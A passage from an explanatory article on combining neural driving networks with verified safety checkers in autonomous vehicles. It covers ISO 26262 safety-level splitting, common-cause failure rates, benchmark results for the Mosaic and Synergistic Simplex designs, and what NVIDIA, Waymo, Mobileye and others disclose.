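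3. The fallback is safe whenever it takes over.
4. A fault that misleads the network does not also mislead the checker.

Verifying the checker is the easiest part, since the RSS distance formula fits on one line and a shield comes with a proof. Recognising every unsafe action is harder, because a checker covers only the dangers somebody has defined. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, gives the example of a police officer who blocks a lane and signals a car to wait. A safety system will avoid hitting the officer, but it will not recognise the signal as an order. A car that drove around the officer at a safe distance would pass every collision check. Certifying such a checker therefore supports a claim about collisions, and the car still depends on the network for everything else.

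### Splitting a safety level

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in car electronics, lets engineers split a safety requirement between two elements and develop at least one of them to a lower safety integrity level (ASIL) than the original. They can split ASIL D, the strictest level, into C plus A, B plus B, or D plus ordinary quality management (QM). If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, every split adds up to the original level.

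The developer of a hybrid would like to use D plus QM, with the checker at D and the network at QM. The standard favours giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects. But each element must also be able to meet the original requirement alone. If the requirement is never to hit a stationary obstacle, the checker has to prevent the collision even when the network steers straight at one.

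The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to rule out interference, such as a network overwriting the checker's memory, and look for common causes that could make both elements fail at once. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, list sensors, preprocessing, hardware, data and development tools as possible sources of such failures. They warn that dividing software into modules does not by itself show independence or justify splitting a level. A certified operating system can keep the network out of the checker's memory, but it cannot stop low sun from blinding a camera that both elements depend on.

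ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and a network that overlooks a pedestrian in unusual clothing has usually not malfunctioned. That failure falls under ISO 21448, which has no integrity levels to split between components. In aviation, EASA's guidance currently rules out the equivalent split.

### What a common cause does to the failure rate

Suppose a network proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses one unsafe action in 10,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe action gets through at a rate of

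$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

or once in ten million hours. Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe proposals have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as an object that neither part sees. The checker misses all of these, and the rate becomes

$$10^{-3} \times \left(0.01 + 0.99 \times 10^{-4}\right) \approx 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

The system is now about 100 times worse, although both parts are as good as before. Improving the checker would hardly help:

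| Unsafe proposals with a common cause | Checker misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest | Checker misses 1 in a million of the rest |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0000001 per hour | 0.000000001 per hour |
| 0.01% | 0.0000002 per hour | 0.0000001 per hour |
| 1% | 0.00001 per hour | 0.00001 per hour |

American traffic has about one death per 2.8 million hours of driving. If every missed action killed someone, the system with independent failures would have about a quarter of that death rate, and the system with a 1% common cause would have 28 times the American rate.

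Testers would struggle to measure either number on the road. To show that the checker misses no more than one unsafe action in 10,000, they would need it to catch about 30,000 unsafe proposals without a miss, and this network would take 30 million hours to produce that many. Developers therefore insert faults artificially, for example by making the planner ignore a car that the sensors have detected. This tests the checker against planning mistakes, but the checker still receives correct information about the car, so the test can confirm the 1 in 10,000 figure but not the 1%.

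### Mosaic

The most informative experiment on a shared check comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. *Mosaic* combines the hand-written planner PDM-Closed with an extended version of the learned planner FlowDrive. The extension adds small disturbances to produce more varied manoeuvres and then selects among the results, so this planner is already partly a hybrid. At each time step, Mosaic works as follows:

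1. Each planner proposes one path.
2. A shared check predicts how other road users will move, assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction. It rejects any path that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds.
3. If both paths pass, a scoring step picks the better one. If the scores are equal, the learned planner's path wins.
4. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

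The score is

$$S = S_{\text{coll}}\, S_{\text{road}}\, S_{\text{dir}}\, G \times \frac{7\,S_{\text{ttc}} + 5\,S_{\text{prog}} + 2\,S_{\text{comf}}}{14}$$

where every term lies between 0 and 1. The first three terms cover collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction, and $G$ penalises standing still. The fraction is a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort. Halving or doubling the weights changed the benchmark result by at most 0.33 points.

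The scoring step is more lenient than the check. Beyond the check's two-second window, a predicted collision that overlaps a tenth of the car's area lowers the score by only a tenth. A path with a possible scrape three seconds ahead could therefore score higher than a slower path without one. The check could still reject that path a moment later, when the scrape comes within two seconds.

#### Scores

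Mosaic beat both of its planners on nuPlan and interPlan:

| Planner | nuPlan, non-reactive | nuPlan, reactive | interPlan, reactive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive, extended | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

TerraZero, the network trained by self-play, has a reactive score of 94.19, level with Mosaic's, so a hybrid is not the only way to reach that score. Like PDM-Closed, Mosaic also benefits from an internal score modelled on nuPlan's.

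The gain on interPlan is much larger. In the ten scenes where crashed cars block the road, both planners scored zero on their own, while Mosaic averaged 29.8, equivalent to completing about three of the ten. It presumably got through by switching planners partway. With jaywalking pedestrians, Mosaic scored 86, against 54 for PDM-Closed and 78 for FlowDrive. In construction zones, all three scored about 18. Mosaic can only choose between the two planners' proposals, so it gains little when neither planner has a good one.

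#### Where the safety came from

Both original planners contain a check of their own, which brakes at 4.05 m/s² if a collision is less than two seconds away. It works only below 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The Karlsruhe team switched these checks off, and then tested the parts of Mosaic separately on the 1,118 reactive scenarios:

| Set-up | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
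|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive, original | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with the shared check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The safety came from the shared check, since either planner alone with that check had about as few collisions as the full system. The differences between the collision counts of 15, 16 and 17 are too small to be meaningful. Combining the planners improved performance by raising the score and reducing the number of scenarios that scored zero.

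Part of the credit belongs to the brakes. A car that starts braking two seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle stops in time if

$$2v \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad v \le 4a$$

The two-second check is enough up to 16 m/s (58 km/h) with braking at 4.05 m/s², and up to 32 m/s (115 km/h) at 8 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², it would be enough only up to 12 m/s (43 km/h). The shared check works at every speed. The experiment changed the braking rate and the check together, so its results can't be used to separate their effects.

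The team examined the 16 remaining collisions and found none that the selection logic had caused. Five scenarios started the car in a collision or immediately before one it could not avoid. Five more involved phantom or unstable objects in nuPlan's recordings. In two, another vehicle was at fault and the benchmark misclassified the collision. The last four came from noise in the recorded detections and from the assumption that other road users keep their speed and direction.

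Those four matter most for the safety argument. If the 12 collisions that were not the planners' fault also occurred without the check, the check prevented 24 of 28 at-fault collisions and missed one in seven. The sample is small, and the team deliberately kept the check simple, but one in seven is far from one in 10,000. The misses also have a common cause, because PDM-Closed uses the same forecast as the check, and when a car turns unexpectedly, that forecast is wrong for both.

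### Giving the checker its own perception

Mosaic's planners and its check all read the same list of objects, so the experiment could not test what happens when that list omits a pedestrian. Sha, who introduced the Simplex architecture, has since worked on a version for this problem. Its safety layer has its own obstacle detector, which uses geometry and lidar instead of a neural network. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height $y$ at distance $x$ satisfies

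$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$ metres, the detector is certain to find an object 30 centimetres high only within 20 metres. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² and gets a lidar scan every half second would have to stay below about 12 metres per second (43 km/h) to be sure of stopping.

This detector can tell that something is there but not what it is or whether it matters, so it causes a lot of needless braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this braking by letting the safety layer use the network's lane detection. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Designers normally avoid giving the safety layer information from an unverified network, because it could corrupt the verified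 part.

Bansal and colleagues work out when the safety layer may use a network's output. They draw the software as a diagram of functions, with arrows for the flow of information, and allow the use only if no chain of arrows connects the output with the function under supervision. The safety layer may use lane detection, because obstacle detection does not use its output or supply its input. An earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector is ruled out, because one fault there could cause errors in both detectors. They prove that, under this rule, a missed obstacle alone still cannot cause a collision.

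#### Results and limits

They tested the design in the CARLA simulator, with no other traffic and in clear daylight. They made the network miss a parked obstacle by replaying its actions from a run without one. Each set-up drove ten times:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the lidar safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
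| Safety layer also uses lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The safety layer prevented every collision, but without lane information it stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. With lane information, it did so in three out of ten. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither version finished the route, because the layer can only bring the car to a full stop, and the test ended when the car stopped.

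In a separate test in nuPlan, the safety layer sent the planner the missed obstacle's location and a request for a new path. The car completed 29 of 39 routes, in cases where it changed lanes before reaching the braking zone. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions of communication in one vehicle.

The proof assumes working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also promises nothing if lane detection fails. Suppose that a lane fault alone causes a crash 30% of the time, that a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and that a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. If both faults occur together, their formulas give the following chances of a crash:

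- 93% with no safety layer;
- 30% with the original safety layer;
- 62% if the layer relies on lane detection.

With these invented numbers, the added risk is large, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. The design therefore makes sense only if the two faults rarely occur together.

Their definition of independence does not guarantee that. In their test, one end-to-end network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and lidar data. The diagram has no arrow between the outputs, but glare or a gap in the training data could corrupt both. The 1% in the earlier calculation represents this kind of shared failure, and engineers would have to measure it because the diagram cannot show it.

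### When intervening is the danger

A checker that can apply the brakes may also brake needlessly, which is itself a hazard, and the network cannot prevent this because the checker overrides it. A checker that examines ten actions a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe action in a million, it stops the car needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the network proposes an unsafe action only once in 1,000 hours, there are about 36 needless stops for every necessary one. Engineers can make the checker more tolerant, but it will then miss more unsafe actions.

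A needless stop can injure people. Suppose two cars are travelling one second apart on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the first brakes at 8 m/s², as Mosaic's emergency stop does. If the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the cars still collide about 3.3 seconds after the first began to brake, with a difference in speed of 12 metres per second (43 km/h).

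Mosaic does not check its emergency stop before using it. The team treats the stop as a last resort, which is reasonable when both planners have proposed trajectories that would lead to a collision. But stopping in a straight line may leave the car on a railway crossing or take it off the road on a bend, and Cruise's car did harm by leaving its lane after it had stopped. A certified fallback therefore needs a list of the places where it is acceptable and a better alternative for other places. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be another way to keep flying.

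#### Switching back and forth

A car that alternates between two good planners can still drive badly. If one planner would pass a parked van now and the other would wait behind it, a car that switches between them every tenth of a second may edge out and stop halfway into the other lane. Lu, Lin and Tian (2025) remark in *Safe Autonomous Lane Changing* that hybrids which override a network often suffer from "switching instability", but do not measure it.

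In four of the 14 scenario types, Mosaic scored below the better of its two planners, by up to 2.4 points, because it occasionally switched to the weaker one. When following another car, for instance, FlowDrive with the shared check scored 95.1 and Mosaic 92.7. This is a modest loss of driving quality in exchange for a higher overall score, but the scores do not show whether switching could become dangerous.

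Control engineers' standard remedy is to prove that the system stays stable if the switches are far enough apart on average. The proof needs a stability analysis of each controller, which engineers seldom have for a large network. Delaying the switch is also unacceptable when the checker has found a danger. A sensible compromise is to switch to the fallback at once but wait before returning control to the network.

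### What developers disclose

NVIDIA describes the clearest split between learned and hand-written driving software. In a January 2026 talk, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the classical software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA is "fully traceable" and took about six or seven years to build (Rev, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026). A "policy and safety evaluator" lets the car's end-to-end network, Alpamayo, drive when confidence in its safety is high enough, and otherwise switches to the classical software. An NVIDIA diagram likewise shows guardrails that pass on either a validated plan from the network or a fallback plan.

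NVIDIA calls the classical software a safety-certified perception and planning stack, so it apparently has its own perception software. That should reduce the risk of a single cause making both systems fail, although they may still share sensors. NVIDIA also describes its guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions", which run on an operating system that meets ASIL D and isolates faults.

The evaluator is the weak point. A Simplex monitor switches when the fallback is about to lose the ability to keep the car safe. Huang's evaluator switches when confidence is low, but a network can be confident and wrong in a scene unlike its training data. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence or how often it switches. He also stressed that every line of code is safety certified. That is less reassuring for a network than for written rules, because a network's behaviour depends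 on its weights.

Waymo calls its AI-based validation layer independent and a "hard backstop". The argument that a simple checker is easy to certify does not apply directly to this layer, because it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. In an earlier post, Waymo said that a component called the World Decoder generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them. If the perception feeding that component misses an object, both could be wrong. Waymo does not say whether the validation layer has another source of information, and readers cannot infer this from the company's crash record, which covers the whole service.

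Mobileye builds RSS into what it calls a compound AI system. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built components, and the company's slides list RSS and the calculation of time to contact among the parts that are written rather than learned. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), the company distinguishes four types of error and uses RSS against planning errors, such as misreading another driver's intentions. Mobileye discloses its rule in more detail than the others, down to the formulas. However, RSS cannot protect against a car that the sensors missed, so Mobileye relies on redundancy for that.

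Wayve, a British company that sells an end-to-end driving network to car makers, discloses much less. It told Tech Brew (2025) that its software works with a car maker's existing base software. That base may include hand-written functions such as emergency braking. If it does, the safety layer belongs to the car maker and may differ between models. A funding statement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan credits Wayve with a "safety-by-design architecture" but does not describe it.

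Tesla's position is the least clear. Mobileye's slides label Tesla's approach "end-to-end" and camera-only, but Mobileye is a competitor. Tesla replaced its rule-based driving code with a network in 2024, though a written check may still limit what the network can do.

### The case against written layers

Developers of end-to-end systems make the serious objection that a layer of written rules on top of the network could bring back the gaps in hand-coded software. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* describes most self-driving software in 2017 as huge hand-coded programs meant to cover every edge case. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, bet on a network because such programs never covered them all. A rule layer could also limit the car's performance to what the rules allow. Even Waymo, which insists on its validation layer, prefers to let data determine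 what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors".

Mobileye's slides express the trade-off in statistical terms. The average squared error of a learned system is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error that remains however much data the system has, and variance is the error that comes from overfitting its training examples. Written structure usually adds bias and reduces variance. Suppose a network chooses how far to stay from parked cars, with no bias and a typical scatter of 0.5 metres. Its average squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. A written rule that shifts the distance by 0.3 metres but reduces the scatter to 0.2 metres lowers the error to $0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$.

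Now suppose that ten times as much data reduces the network's own scatter to 0.2 metres. Its squared error is then 0.04 without the rule and at least 0.09 with it, so the rule that made the weaker network more accurate makes this one less accurate. This is the best argument against written layers, and it gets stronger as networks improve.

One reply is that an average is the wrong measure for a safety layer, which is there for rare, large errors that barely affect the average. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk because even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also favours a structured design between modular and pure end-to-end ones, partly because it is easier to interpret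 and validate.

A missing rule also does less harm in a checker than in a planner. A hand-written planner with no rule for crashed cars gets stuck behind them, whereas a checker without that rule lets the network's action through, so the car drives as it would have without the checker. Mosaic's results fit this. Adding the shared check to either planner raised its score slightly, because the points gained by avoiding collisions outweighed those lost to extra braking.

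The objection is much stronger against rules that prescribe how to drive. Holding a network to PDM-Closed's limit of one metre either side of the path would stop it from getting around a blocked lane, and the rule would hold back better networks more. A rule against driving into space that another road user occupies forbids almost nothing a good driver would want to do. Developers can keep such a rule however good their networks become, provided the checker detects the other road user without relying on the network.
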